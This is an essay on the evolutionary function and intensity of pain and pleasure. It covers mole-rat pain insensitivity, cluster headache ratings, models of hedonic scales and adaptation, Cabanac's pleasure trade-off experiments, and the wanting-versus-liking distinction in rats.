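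The best-supported explanation concerns the Highveld mole-rat, which shares its burrows with aggressive stinging ants. Extracts from the ants caused pain-like behaviour in several other mole-rat species but not in this one. When given a drug that blocks a particular nerve-cell channel, Highveld mole-rats began reacting to the venom. Smith and colleagues conclude that the species lost this pain because losing it allowed the animals to live in places that other mole-rats avoid. The experiments don't show whether the painlessness or the ants came first, but they could easily have refuted the explanation by showing that the extracts hurt Highveld mole-rats as much as the others.

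Their explanation for the naked mole-rat's indifference to acid is less secure. Naked mole-rats sleep in piles underground, where carbon dioxide probably builds up and makes their tissues more acidic, so acid pain would bother them constantly without helping. One piece of evidence for this is that many hibernating animals, whose tissues may also become acidic, have a similar change in Nav1.7, while close relatives that don't hibernate lack it. But the other two species that don't react to acid live alone, and nobody has measured the carbon dioxide in naked mole-rats' sleeping chambers. For capsaicin, Smith and colleagues can only suggest that the animals eat roots containing similar substances, and they say there is no information about whether the roots do.

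### Severe pains that protect nobody

So selection can apparently remove one kind of pain without removing the others. That makes it harder to explain why people still have some terrible pains that seem useless to them.

*Cluster headache is one of the most intensely painful human conditions* (Burish, Pearson and colleagues, 2020) is a survey of people with cluster headache, which causes attacks of pain around the eye or temple on one side of the head. According to *Quantifying the Global Burden of Extreme Pain from Cluster Headaches*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, 1,604 of them rated its pain from 0 to 10, along with the pain of other conditions they had experienced. The lifestyle website Tyla gives the survey's figures for heart attacks and stab wounds.

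| Condition | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Cluster headache | 9.7 |
| Labour | 7.2 |
| Kidney stones | 6.9 |
| Gunshot wound | 6.0 |
| Migraine | 5.4 |
| Heart attack | 5.0 |
| Stab wound | 4.9 |

If pain increased with danger, heart attacks and gunshot wounds should rank near the top. The ranking is less reliable than it looks, because everyone in the survey had cluster headaches and probably judged other pains against them, only 25 people rated a gunshot wound, and people whose heart attack or wound killed them couldn't answer. Even with better data, though, cluster headache would probably still rank higher for pain than for danger. It is a primary headache, which means no other disease causes it.

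Much of the danger in cluster headache comes from the pain itself. *Non‐Invasive Vagus Nerve Stimulation in Cluster Headache* reports that attacks last from 15 minutes to three hours, can come up to eight times a day, and drive 55 percent of patients to consider suicide. The smoke-detector principle explains false alarms only when they do much less harm than the threat they guard against, so it doesn't cover a false alarm that can lead to death.

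Kidney stones are a slightly different problem, because something is wrong in the body. But for most of human history, someone with a stone could do little except wait for it to pass. Neither running away nor keeping still would have helped much, so by the reasoning about lions, the pain should be mild.

Chronic pain affects far more people. Nesse and Schulkin report that 10 percent of people in the United States have chronic severe back pain, which accounts for more years lived with disability than any other condition. Some people with chronic pain have no injury that doctors can find. Others feel pain in a limb they no longer have, as *What Is Pain?* notes, and that pain can't be protecting the limb.

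Nesse and Schulkin suggest that chronic pain may be a harmful side effect of sensitization. A painful episode makes the system more sensitive, which makes another episode more likely. Suppose each episode brings on half an episode more, on average. The total is then 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or two episodes, and the pain dies away. If each brings on 0.9 of an episode, the total is ten. If each brings on one or more, the pain can go on forever. Natural selection may have favoured a setting that usually stays below that limit, because most individuals benefit from the extra protection, even though some exceed the limit.

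This is a reasonable guess, and the squid show that the protection can be real, but Nesse and Schulkin themselves call it speculation. They also suggest that modern life may make chronic pain more common, for instance through long hours of sitting or regular use of painkillers. In rats, repeated doses of morphine made pain after surgery last longer. But they have no good figures for chronic pain among hunter-gatherers, so it's hard to know how much of the problem is new.

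### Dangers that don't hurt

Other dangers cause too little pain, or none. People don't notice carbon monoxide because the feeling of suffocation comes mostly from carbon dioxide building up in the blood. Carbon monoxide stops the blood from carrying oxygen without causing that build-up. An early cancer can grow for years without hurting, and often starts to hurt only when it presses on a nerve or spreads into bone.

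The defender can reply that pain tracks the dangers an animal's ancestors could have done something about, as the example of the brain suggested. Our ancestors couldn't do anything about a small tumour in the pancreas, so an alarm would have used energy and caused distress without saving anyone. Carbon monoxide is less clear, because people have burned fires in shelters for a very long time and could have walked outside. The defender has to say either that it killed too few people for natural selection to favour a detector, or that a suitable detector happened not to evolve.

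The reply is reasonable, because a response is worthwhile only if it prevents enough harm to outweigh its drawbacks. A deadly danger that nobody can do anything about therefore shouldn't hurt. But the same reasoning applies to severe pains. If early cancer is painless because our ancestors couldn't treat it, then kidney stones should be painless for the same reason, so the reply makes their severe pain more puzzling.

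A defender could say that the pain of a kidney stone is a by-product. The tube between the kidney and the bladder may hurt because it has the same kind of stretch detectors as the gut, where pain can at least teach an animal what not to eat. Or the pain may have been useful because it made people cry out, and others looked after them. Nesse and Schulkin mention this use of pain, and it might also apply to labour, where a helper can save both mother and child. Either explanation could be true, but each needs its own evidence. For example, if the pain is a by-product, other blockages that stretch the same tube as much should hurt as badly, however dangerous they are.

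The reply becomes unfalsifiable when the pain itself is the only evidence for what our ancestors could do. Someone can then infer that there must once have been a useful response to any condition that hurts, and none to any that doesn't. If a case doesn't fit, they can call the pain a false alarm or a by-product, or blame a change in the environment, as Spencer did. All of these happen, but someone who can choose among them after seeing the result can explain any pain.

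To avoid this, researchers have to estimate the danger and the value of responding before they look at the pain. This is roughly what happened with the Highveld mole-rat, where anyone could examine the ants and their venom, but nobody has yet done it for the capsaicin in the roots. For people, researchers could ask doctors and anthropologists to rate how much rest, escape or help would have improved someone's chances after each of fifty injuries and illnesses, without modern medicine. They could ask a separate group of patients how much each one hurts. If the two sets of ratings hardly matched, that would count heavily against the idea.

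The idea would also be weaker if many dangers didn't hurt even though our ancestors often faced them, could easily escape them and had bodies that could already detect them. Sunburn is fairly close to this kind of danger. It starts to hurt hours after the skin needed shade, when all a person can do is stay out of the sun the next day.

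## How intense do the strongest feelings need to be?

A burn should feel worse to an animal than a thorn in the foot, so that the animal gets away from the fire before it deals with the thorn. But that only puts the two pains in order. It doesn't settle how bad the burn has to feel. The table shows two imaginary creatures that rank the same five threats, one on a scale that ends at 10 and the other on a scale that ends at 1,000. (Assume for now that one unit of pain is equally bad in both.)

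| Threat | Pain on the scale to 10 | Pain on the scale to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fly bite | 2 | 200 |
| Thorn in the foot | 4 | 400 |
| A day without water | 6 | 600 |
| Broken leg | 8 | 800 |
| Burning skin | 10 | 1,000 |

Both creatures attend to a burn before a broken leg, and to a broken leg before thirst. They also take the same risks. A 20 percent chance of a broken leg counts as 1.6 for one creature and 160 for the other. For each, that is less than a fly bite that is sure to happen, so both would accept the chance of a broken leg to avoid the bite. Someone who watched both creatures for their whole lives could not tell which one suffered more in a fire.

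This works only if their pleasures differ by the same factor as their pains. The creature with the short scale will step on a thorn to get a meal that is worth 5 to it. The other creature will do the same if the meal is worth 500 to it, but will stay hungry if the meal is worth only 5. Natural selection can therefore adjust the relative strength of a creature's feelings, but these choices don't determine the size of the whole scale.

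### Range and resolution

The two creatures have different ranges, but they could have the same resolution. Suppose one can tell two pains apart only if they differ by at least 2, and the other only if they differ by at least 200. Each can then distinguish five levels of pain.

In *Evolution of utilities* (2011), the economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson point out that better options can always get higher values, however narrow the range. But a creature is likely to confuse two options whose values are close together. Suppose the creature with the short scale has to rank ten threats instead of five. It could raise the top of its scale from 10 to 20, which the philosopher Henry Shevlin calls expansion, or keep the top at 10 and notice differences of 1 instead of 2, which he calls compression. Either would give it ten levels, but only expansion would make its worst pain worse.

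Wladimir Alonso and Cynthia Schuck-Paim, who work on measuring animal welfare, ask which of these happened as nervous systems became more complex. Humans have a wide range and fine resolution. The first animals to feel anything may have had neither. Alonso suspects that simple animals such as earthworms still feel only mild pain, while a mouse can suffer about as intensely as a monkey. But an early animal could have had a wide range with very few levels. In the extreme case, it would have felt either nothing or the worst pain possible.

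They suggest counting the degrees of response an animal shows to harm, since an animal that responds in ten degrees must distinguish at least ten levels of something. The count could reveal a lot about resolution, but it would be the same for both creatures in the table.

### What extreme pain might cost

Alonso and Schuck-Paim argue that extreme pain needs a separate explanation, because mild or moderate pain is enough to keep an animal away from most dangers. Extreme pain might be useful because it reliably overrides every other motive, so that a burning animal stops eating or courting at once. It might also help an animal learn that some harms are far worse than others, which is most useful to animals that live long and have many ways to respond.

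They weigh this against the drawbacks of strong emotions, which affect the whole body, including its stress hormones. Prolonged distress can interfere with feeding, breeding and the immune system. They conclude that selection should produce extreme pain only in animals whose responses to it bring enough benefit to outweigh these drawbacks. Extreme pain might never evolve in a short-lived animal with few possible responses.

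Most of the evidence for the drawbacks comes from lasting distress, but an animal that touches a fire may be in agony for only a few seconds. Part of the burden comes from a racing heart and stress hormones, which a fleeing animal may need even if its pain is mild. Alonso and Schuck-Paim accept that the evidence doesn't directly establish the drawbacks of extreme pain.

The benefit of stronger feelings is also uncertain. On the short scale, a burn at 10 already takes priority over a broken leg at 8. A larger gap would help if feelings fluctuated so much that the leg sometimes hurt more than the burn, but lowering the leg's pain to 5 would also widen the gap without making any pain stronger.

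One critic answered that the drawbacks of intense feelings hardly matter in an emergency. If an animal will die unless it escapes, a feeling more intense than necessary does no harm, because escaping matters more than anything the feeling interrupts. Alonso and Schuck-Paim replied that the feeling might not have to be intense, since even very simple organisms flee from threats, apparently without feeling anything. The critic agreed, and said that needless agony might exist anyway.

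### Dolores and Mildred

The critic then imagined two simple creatures, Dolores and Mildred, who are the first of their kinds to feel anything. Both feel pain only when they are about to starve. Dolores's pain is agonising and Mildred's is mild, but both pains are strong enough to make finding food the top priority. The agony doesn't stop Dolores from doing what she must to eat. Would natural selection prefer Mildred?

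If Mildred feels mild pain when she is starving and nothing when she is thirsty, she has as little reason to stop for water as Dolores, who might be so desperate for food that she would forget to drink. The critic asked how we could know that a brain needs more energy to produce agony, since subtle, mild feelings might need more.

Alonso conceded most of this. He agreed that selection can't remove the extra pain if it has no drawbacks, and he wouldn't claim that more intense feelings always use more energy. He still made the weaker claim that some ways of producing very intense feelings may involve more of the brain and body.

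The example also depends on Dolores and Mildred having only one feeling each. If both also felt thirst on a scale from 0 to 10, and starvation felt like 8 to Mildred and 800 to Dolores, they would behave differently. When thirst reached 9, Mildred would go to drink, but Dolores would keep looking for food and might die of thirst. Her agony would again be harmless to her survival if her thirst also ran to 1,000. So the thought experiment is a good argument that scaling all feelings up together could make no difference to fitness, but a poor argument that a single pain could become more intense on its own without affecting fitness.

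### How needless agony could persist

If the size of the scale makes no difference to fitness, chance may have determined it. A neutral trait can spread or disappear by luck, which biologists call drift. The critic suggested that unnecessary agony might be like the human chin, which sticks out for no obvious purpose. Alonso accepts that this is possible but doubts it is usual, because the extra intensity would need to have no drawbacks. It would also be very hard to check, because only differences that leave behaviour unchanged could drift freely.

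False alarms are a reason to expect some limit on how intense fear gets. Of the 100 noises in Nesse's lion example, two come from lions on average, and an animal that is attacked loses 10,000 calories. Suppose ordinary fear gets the animal away from 90 percent of lions and terror gets it away from 91 percent. Terror then saves 2 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 200 calories, so it is worthwhile only if it uses fewer than 2 extra calories per noise. If terror doesn't improve the animal's chances, any extra energy it uses is wasted. False alarms limit fear more than the pain of burns, because an animal that feels its skin burning is usually being burned.

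Selection may also be weak in the situations where pain is worst, because many of the animals in them die whatever they feel. Alonso answers that fires, predators and severe injuries recur in every generation, so even a small improvement in survival can matter. Suppose one animal in 100 gets caught in a fire, and extreme pain raises its chance of survival from 1 to 2 percent. Averaged over all animals, the advantage is about 0.01 percent, so the trait would take about 92,000 generations to spread from one animal in 10,000 to half the population. In a small population, chance would probably determine whether the trait spread or disappeared before then. If extreme pain raised survival from 50 to 60 percent instead, the same spread would take about 9,200 generations.

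Tomasik notes that selection has no direct effect on what a doomed animal feels, so the pain of being eaten alive could vastly outweigh every pleasure the animal has ever had. Selection does limit that pain indirectly, because the same nerves produce the pain of smaller injuries.

Extreme pain could also be a by-product. If nerve cells respond roughly in proportion to the damage they detect, a severe injury will produce an intense signal, even if selection never favoured extreme pain itself. Alonso finds this plausible, but adds that the proportional response could itself be useful, because worse damage calls for a quicker reaction. The explanation fits burns and broken bones fairly well. It is less convincing for cluster headache, where there is no large injury to detect, and it does not by itself explain why badly wounded soldiers can feel no pain.

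### A scale centred on expectations

This leaves open how a creature should use whatever range of feeling it has. In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2005), the economists Rayo and Becker treat happiness as an imperfect tool for comparing options. They assume that happiness has a highest and a lowest possible level, and that a creature can't rank two options if the happiness it expects from them differs by too little.

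Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forager can climb one of two trees. One yields 52 fruits a day on average and the other 48, but luck typically moves the day's haul up or down by about 10. Happiness runs from 0 to 1, and the forager can't tell which tree is better if the average happiness they bring differs by less than 0.1. If happiness rises evenly from 0 for no fruit to 1 for 100 fruits, the trees bring an average happiness of 0.52 and 0.48. The difference is only 0.04, so the forager has to pick at random. Now suppose happiness is 1 for any haul of 50 or more and 0 otherwise. The better tree makes the forager happy on about 58 percent of days and the worse one on about 42 percent. Average happiness now differs by about 0.16, which is enough for the forager to choose the better tree.

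Rayo and Becker prove that the best function in their model always has this shape:

happiness = 1 if the haul is at least *ŷ*, and 0 if it is smaller.

The reference point *ŷ* lies between the average result the creature can expect from its best option and the average result of the worst option it still confuses with the best. As the creature gets better at noticing differences, *ŷ* moves towards the average result of the best option.

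They use this to explain why pleasure fades. Suppose the forager moves to a richer forest, where the trees yield 92 and 88 fruits. If the reference point stays at 50, both trees make the forager happy almost every day, and it can't tell which is better. If the reference point moves up to 90, the difference returns to 0.16, but the forager is again happy on only 58 percent of days, even though it eats far more than before. Collins (2013), in *The evolution of happiness*, compares this to walking from sunlight into a dark room, where a person sees nothing until their eyes adjust to the small differences there. Rayo and Becker use the same comparison.

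In the simplest version, where good conditions tend to last, the reference point is whatever the creature got last time. A second version adds other foragers, because a poor haul means less if everybody had a bad day. The reference point becomes

*ŷ* = own haul last time + average haul of the others now − average haul of the others last time.

If a forager's haul rises from 50 to 55 while the others' hauls rise from 50 to 60, its reference point is 60 and it is disappointed. If all the hauls stay the same the next day, its reference point is 55 and the disappointment ends. So the model predicts that a neighbour who has just become richer is more annoying than one who has always been richer.

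All-or-nothing happiness is unrealistic. In an appendix, Rayo and Becker assume that moving away from a neutral level of happiness harms the body, and that the harm increases with the *n*th power of the distance from neutral. If *n* is 2, the strength of a feeling is proportional to the gap between the result and what the creature expected. If *n* is 4, doubling that gap makes the feeling only about 26 percent stronger. Such a creature would feel small surprises keenly and would seldom come near its highest or lowest possible level of happiness.

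The model doesn't predict how wide the scale should be. Rayo and Becker set its ends at 0 and 1 because the exact width makes no difference to their results. They say a wider scale would help the creature, but only because they hold fixed the smallest difference it can notice. If that difference grew in proportion to the scale, as it does for the two creatures in the table, widening the scale wouldn't help. They also assume that a wider scale needs a brain that is bigger or uses more energy, which the case of Dolores calls into question.

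Pain fits the model less well than pleasure does. A broken leg should go on hurting for as long as the animal needs to protect it, even though the animal has come to expect the pain. Perez-Truglia (2012) makes this objection in *On the causes and consequences of hedonic adaptation* and proposes that sensations that warn or defend don't fade, while others do. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* goes further and argues that feelings fade through a range of different processes. If so, the comparison with eyes adjusting to a dark room may suit only some of them. Studies in which rising incomes leave a whole society no happier appear to support the model, but Collins warns that some researchers think this result comes from asking people to rate their happiness on a scale with a fixed top score.

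Rayo and Becker describe the best arrangement without explaining how a brain would find it. *Adaptive utility* (Robson, Whitehead and Robalino, 2023) makes the basic idea more plausible by proposing a simple mechanism that adjusts the scale in real time to the rewards a creature meets. This mechanism eventually makes the creature's mistakes as rare as possible. In this model, too, pleasures fade, and the creature comes to prefer consumption that keeps rising.

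Pleasures may also fade because this speeds up learning. In *The pursuit of happiness*, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) simulated learners whose reward was a weighted sum of the actual reward, the actual reward minus what the learner expected, and the actual reward minus a fixed level it aspired to. These learners learned faster than ordinary ones in many environments, partly because disappointment made them explore. If a learner aspires to 0.5 and finds nothing, it scores −0.5 and has a reason to look elsewhere, whereas an ordinary learner scores 0. The learners with aspirations were also "less happy", although this means only that their rewards were lower. They did badly when they aspired to too much, and when many options were nearly the same, they remained dissatisfied and learned no faster.

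People don't seem to foresee how quickly their pleasures will fade, and this failure may be useful too. A forager that foresaw its reference point rising might gather less today to be happier tomorrow. In their draft paper *The Evolution of Decision and Experienced Utilities*, Robson and Samuelson (2010) start from psychologists' reports that people routinely expect more enjoyment from their choices than they get. They suggest that selection may have produced this mistake because it leads to better choices.

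### Should short-lived animals feel less?

An animal with little time left has less to lose by taking a risk. Suppose a long-lived animal can still expect ten offspring and a short-lived one can expect one. A meal near a predator would add 0.1 offspring for either animal but carries a 2 percent chance of death. The long-lived animal would lose 0.2 offspring on average from the risk, so it should stay away. The short-lived animal would lose only 0.02, so it should eat.

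Tomasik considers whether short-lived animals, including insects if they feel anything, should therefore feel less fear and perhaps less pain. Suppose the meal brings the long-lived animal a pleasure of 1 and the danger brings it a fear of 2. The short-lived animal will make the right choice if its pleasure is also 1 and its fear is only 0.2. But it will make the same choice if its fear is 2, like the long-lived animal's, and its pleasure is 10. It then suffers as much as the long-lived animal from each fright or injury, and probably more often, since it takes more risks.

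We can't tell which possibility is right from fitness alone, because fitness depends only on what the animal does. Tomasik gives an example that supports the second one. An injury that removes a tenth of a monkey's expected offspring, such as the loss of a finger, would presumably be very painful. A cockroach might feel just as much pain from an injury that removes a tenth of its own expected offspring, because it loses the same share of everything it stands to gain.

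Carl Shulman, whose ideas prompted part of Tomasik's essay, thinks weaker feelings are more likely in simple animals. He argues that these animals need fewer levels of feeling, which evolution could most easily provide with less intense emotions. Others conclude the opposite, that an animal with few levels is never far from its worst one. Neither conclusion follows from the number of levels alone, since five levels could fit on a scale that ends at 10 or one that ends at 1,000.

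The behavioural evidence is also mixed. Some Brazilian fig wasps live only one or two days as adults and fight to the death over figs to lay their eggs in, which is the recklessness the argument predicts. Yet fruit flies, which are also short-lived, learn to avoid a smell paired with an electric shock. The same reasoning implies that animals should become more reckless as they age, but people become more careful. Tomasik suggests this may be because people's children depend on them, or because evolution never linked the strength of fear to age. He recommends collecting data on the risks different animals take, and warns against using such a speculative argument to dismiss the suffering of insects. Even good data on risks would only show how strong an animal's fears are relative to its own pleasures.

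### What could "13 times as painful" mean?

The table's comparison of the two creatures assumed that a unit of pain was equally bad in both. Another critic of Alonso and Schuck-Paim asked what such a unit could be, and where the 13 comes from if someone says that one experience is 13 times as painful as another.

The critic knew of only one rigorous answer, which uses John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. Experience A is 13 times as painful as experience B if a rational creature would be indifferent between a 1 in 13 chance of A and the certainty of B. By this test, a burn is five times as bad as a fly bite for both creatures in the table. But the test can't show that one creature's burn is 100 times as bad as the other's, because they make the same choices.

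When comparing people, we can get around this by assuming that some experience is about equally bad for everyone. If a stubbed toe is one unit of pain for each of us, we can express our other pains in stubbed toes and compare them. The critic could imagine doing something similar for other mammals and birds, but had no idea what experience could serve as the unit for a fly.

Alonso and Schuck-Paim compare animal pain with human pain. They sort pains into annoying, hurtful, disabling and excruciating, where excruciating means the worst that a person might feel, for instance under severe torture. One sign they use to place an animal's pain on this scale is how far the pain takes over the animal's behaviour. But an animal whose worst pain was mild by human standards might also stop everything else it was doing when it felt that pain, so they also consider the animal's nervous system, its evolutionary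 history and how much painkiller it needs.

Alonso is optimistic that a universal scale exists, and that scientists will one day be able to say that a pain of −2.456 is equally bad for a human, a fish and a fly. He admits that this is highly speculative. His main evidence is that, in animals with backbones, more intense pain goes with stronger and more widespread activity in the nervous system. But those studies presumably compare a mild pain and a severe pain in the same individual. They don't show that an animal with less nerve activity than a person is in less pain, because the same amount of activity might go with different amounts of pain in different species. The critic wasn't sure what a proof would look like, since someone who knew everything about how a fly's brain produces its choices could work out how its pains compare with one another and still not know how any of them compares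 with ours.

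## Why do food and sex please more than comfort?

Most people would probably name food or sex as their greatest bodily pleasure before a room at the right temperature. The stand-in idea doesn't seem to fully explain this. An animal that doesn't eat dies and one that doesn't mate leaves no descendants, but an animal that freezes also dies, often sooner than one that starves. The need for air is even more urgent, yet hardly anyone counts breathing as a pleasure, except perhaps a swimmer who has just come up after too long underwater.

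The swimmer example suggests that the easy explanation is wrong because an animal has to decide whether to eat now, not how much food or air matters in general. A useful pleasure would therefore track how much the next meal, hour of warmth or mating adds to the animal's fitness in its present state.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a male mouse can expect four more offspring if he survives the night, and that mating now would add 0.5. Eating raises his chance of survival by 1 percentage point if he is well fed and by 30 points if he is starving. Getting warm raises his chance of survival by 40 points on a freezing night and makes no difference on a mild one. The table gives the expected gain in offspring.

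| The mouse's state | Eating | Getting warm | Mating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well fed, mild night | 0.04 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Starving, mild night | 1.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Well fed, freezing night | 0.04 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

Each option comes first in one of the three rows, so no fixed ranking of pleasures would serve the mouse well.

But real animals don't always follow the table. In Sachs and Marsan's *Male rats prefer sex to food after 6 days of food deprivation*, thirty male rats went without food for up to six days and were then given food and a receptive female at the same time. Twenty-five ejaculated twice within half an hour, and 21 of those didn't eat until afterwards. Hunger made the rats slower to start mating, but they then needed less stimulation to ejaculate for the first time.

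The second row of the table implies that a starving rat should eat before mating. But the food would still be there half an hour later, whereas in the wild a receptive female might not be. If delaying the meal lowers his chance of survival by 1 point, it reduces his expected offspring by 0.04, while losing the female reduces them by 0.5. The better choice therefore depends on how much he loses by delaying each one. This explanation is after the fact. A sharper test would offer starving rats food that was about to disappear and a female that would stay.

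### The same warmth, pleasant and unpleasant

Pleasure changes with the body's state, at least in people. In 1971 the physiologist Michel Cabanac named this effect alliesthesia, from Greek words for "changed" and "sensation". A person who is too cold enjoys moderate warmth on the skin and dislikes cold, while a person who is too hot feels the opposite. A flavour that is delicious to a hungry person becomes dull or unpleasant to a full one. According to *Fasting for 24 Hours Heightens Reward from Food and Food-Related Cues*, Cabanac measured this by having people repeatedly drink a sweet glucose solution and rate how pleasant it was.

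Whether something feels pleasant depends on the body's target as well as its actual state. *The Response of Human Thermal Sensation and Its Prediction to Temperature Step-Change* gives the example of a person with a body temperature of 37.5°C. The normal target is about 37°C, so this person is slightly too warm and finds more warmth unpleasant. If a fever raises the target to 38°C, the same person is too cold and finds warmth pleasant.

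Alliesthesia largely explains why comfort pleases so little. Cabanac found that warmth and cold are strongly pleasant only while they are bringing the body back to its normal temperature, and become almost neutral once it gets there. "Comfort" mostly refers to this later state, in which body temperature no longer needs correcting, so it is unfair to compare it with eating when hungry. Getting into a hot bath after a day in the snow is a fairer comparison, and many people would rate that very highly.

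Some difference probably remains, because people enjoy dessert when they are no longer hungry but seldom enjoy extra heat when they are already warm. One possible reason is that the body can store extra food as fat but can't store warmth for the winter, and overheating soon does damage. Extra matings can also add offspring, at least for males. If that is right, food and sex stay pleasant for longer because extra amounts stay useful for longer. Nobody seems to have tested this across many kinds of pleasure.

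The link between pleasure and need is also looser than Cabanac first thought. *Effect of time-of-day on human dynamic thermal perception* reports that warming or cooling part of the skin can be pleasant even when the body's core temperature hasn't changed. This pleasure may still be useful, since the skin usually cools before the core does.

### Paying for one pleasure with another

An animal that is both hungry and cold needs some way to compare the two. Cabanac (1992), in *Pleasure the common currency*, proposed that people and animals do this by adding up the pleasure and displeasure that each course of action brings and choosing the largest total. If a snack is worth 4 and the cold walk to get it is worth −3, the total is 1 and the trip is worthwhile, but it wouldn't be if the walk were worth −5.

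To test this, he and his colleagues first asked people to rate their feelings and later, in separate sessions, let them choose. In one experiment, people in swimsuits and tennis shoes walked on a treadmill at 3 km an hour in a room that could be as cold as 5°C. They rated the temperature and the effort separately at 25 combinations of temperature and slope. Then the experimenters fixed either the temperature or the slope and let the walkers set the other. At 10°C, one walker chose a very steep slope of 23.5 percent. On a level treadmill, the same walker chose 26°C. These choices fell where the earlier ratings of temperature and effort had a positive sum. They made sense physically too, because climbing produces heat.

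Another experiment tested how much cold people would put up with to keep playing a video game. Twelve people played for an hour in one session and rated their enjoyment every five minutes. In a second session, they rated the temperature as the room cooled from 25°C to 7°C. In the third, they played while the room cooled and could leave whenever they wanted. Cabanac predicted that each person would leave when the displeasure of the cold, as rated in the second session, equaled the pleasure of the game, as rated in the first.

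The predicted and actual times correlated at 0.977, where 1 would be a perfect match. On average, people stayed about five minutes longer than predicted. Cabanac suggests that when the two feelings are equal, a person has no more reason to leave than to stay, so they leave only after a few more minutes of cooling. A high correlation alone would be weak evidence, since people who don't mind the cold will both rate it mildly and stay longer. But Cabanac predicted the number of minutes, and it is harder to explain in this way why he was only about five minutes off when stays ranged from roughly ten minutes to more than an hour. The main weakness is that the study had only 12 participants.

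People can also weigh money against pain. In *Money versus pain* (Cabanac, 1986), ten men sat against a wall without a chair. Cabanac paid them between 0.2 and about 7.8 francs for every 20 seconds, depending on the session. Their thighs began to hurt after 15 seconds on average, and the pain then rose steadily. The time they held out increased with the logarithm of the pay, so each 2.5-fold increase in the rate added roughly the same number of seconds. Cabanac concluded that money loses value when it has to compensate for pain. Tired muscles may also have contributed to this pattern, since more pay can't keep a person up once their legs give way.

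Rats make similar choices. Cabanac's group gave them unlimited ordinary food in a warm shelter, and once a week put tastier food at the end of a 16-metre maze, in a strong wind at −15°C. The rats ran out for short meals and rushed back to warm up. When they especially liked the food, they ate up to half of that day's nutrients in the cold, and some got frostbite on their ears or tails. For less tasty food, they went only once or twice. They didn't need these trips to stay alive, so they apparently took the risks for the taste alone.

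Even bumblebees will tolerate heat to get sweeter food. In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022) offered bees a choice between unheated feeders and feeders at 55°C, hot enough to harm them. The bees avoided the hot feeders when the unheated ones held very sweet solution, but used them more as the unheated solution became weaker. They chose by colours they had learned to associate with each feeder, so the trade-off involved the brain and wasn't just a reflex. This doesn't show that they felt pleasure, because a brain could make the same comparison without feeling anything.

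Pleasure may be a common currency, but the evidence that it has a stable exchange rate is poor. In *The Price of Pain and the Value of Suffering*, Vlaev, Seymour and colleagues (2009) used an auction to challenge the assumption that people trade money for relief at a fixed rate. In *The aversive value of pain in human decision-making*, people who saw offers of up to $10 wanted more money to accept pain than people who saw offers of up to $5. We would expect this if, as Rayo and Becker argued, a creature's feelings depend on how outcomes compare with what it has come to expect. Pleasure may therefore rank a person's current options quite well without giving each one a value that stays the same from day to day.

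### Wanting something that has always been nasty

So far "pleasure" has covered both the enjoyment of a thing and the pull towards it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge argues that these are separate, and calls the pull "wanting" and the enjoyment "liking". In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) concluded from animals with depleted dopamine that this brain chemical provides the pull of a reward but not the enjoyment. In *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, they add that large, robust brain systems produce wanting, while liking depends on smaller and more fragile ones.

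In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested how suddenly wanting can change. They fitted 12 rats with tubes that squirted liquid into their mouths. When one metal lever came out of the wall, with its own sound, the rat got a solution about three times as salty as seawater. A second lever came before sugar water, and a third before nothing. After at least 50 squirts, the rats nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

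The researchers then injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe salt shortage, a state these rats had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and gnawed it, and they pressed it over 1,000 percent more than on any earlier day. They treated the other two levers as before. Once their salt levels had recovered, the salt lever attracted them much less.

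The learner in the berry example could not have done this, because it would have needed several pleasant tastes of salt to raise its estimate of the lever. Robinson and Berridge use a formula that, leaving out rewards further in the future, comes to

wanting = learned value + log *κ*,

where *κ* (kappa) depends on the animal's present state. In the state in which the rat learned, *κ* is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so wanting equals the learned value. If that value is −3 and a salt shortage raises log *κ* to 5, wanting jumps to 2 at once.

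This describes the result, but as it stands it would make all three levers more attractive. For only the salt lever to change, *κ* has to apply specifically to salt, and the rat has to remember that this lever signalled a salty taste, not just something nasty. Robinson and Berridge accept the point about memory. They also note that in earlier experiments, rats that had to work out which action would get them salt often failed until they had tasted it in the new state. So the sudden change may depend on the animal seeing something, such as a lever, that it connects with the taste.

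The arrangement is useful in the wild, where an animal that runs short of salt may not have time to relearn its tastes. Robinson and Berridge mention elephants in Kenya that had chewed salty rocks in a volcanic cave and later followed the smell of the volcano's smoke back to the cave.

The experiment separates wanting from remembered liking, because the rats had never enjoyed that much salt, but it doesn't separate wanting from liking altogether. More than 80 percent of the rats also stuck out their tongues or licked their paws when they saw the lever, as rats do when something tastes good. When they tasted the salt again later that day, they made about 40 times as many of these movements as before. The need for salt apparently changed both how much the rats wanted it and how much they liked it, which is an example of alliesthesia.

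### Why sex needs a pleasure of its own

Salt, food and warmth all supply something the body lacks, but no animal dies from not mating. An animal that felt only hunger, thirst, cold and pain might live a long and healthy life and leave no descendants. Those feelings would even discourage it from mating, which uses energy, attracts predators and can lead to fights, so something else has to motivate animals to mate.

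The birth of offspring comes too late to reinforce mating. A rat gives birth about three weeks after mating, and by then she has done thousands of other things. The father may not be there at all. This is the credit assignment problem again, and a reward at the moment of mating solves it. That reward can't explain an animal's first mating, so there must also be an attraction that comes before any experience. The reward can teach the animal where, how and with whom to mate again.

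Researchers usually test for such a reward by letting an animal mate and then putting it in whichever compartment of a box it had liked less. If the animal later spends more time there, it has presumably linked the place with something good. *Modeling Human Sexual Motivation in Rodents* reports that male rats develop a strong preference for the compartment after ejaculating, a weaker one after several penetrations without ejaculation, and none after mounting without penetration. The reward is thus strongest for the act that can lead to offspring.

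Male quail learn in a similar way. *Behavioral, Neural, and Molecular Mechanisms of Conditioned Mate Preference* describes an experiment in which they lingered near a window where they had seen a female, but only if they had copulated with her before. Dopamine seems to matter for this kind of learning. Sexual experience normally makes male rats more motivated to mate, but *Haloperidol challenge during copulation prevents subsequent increase in male sexual motivation* (2000) found that it doesn't if they mate under a drug that blocks dopamine.

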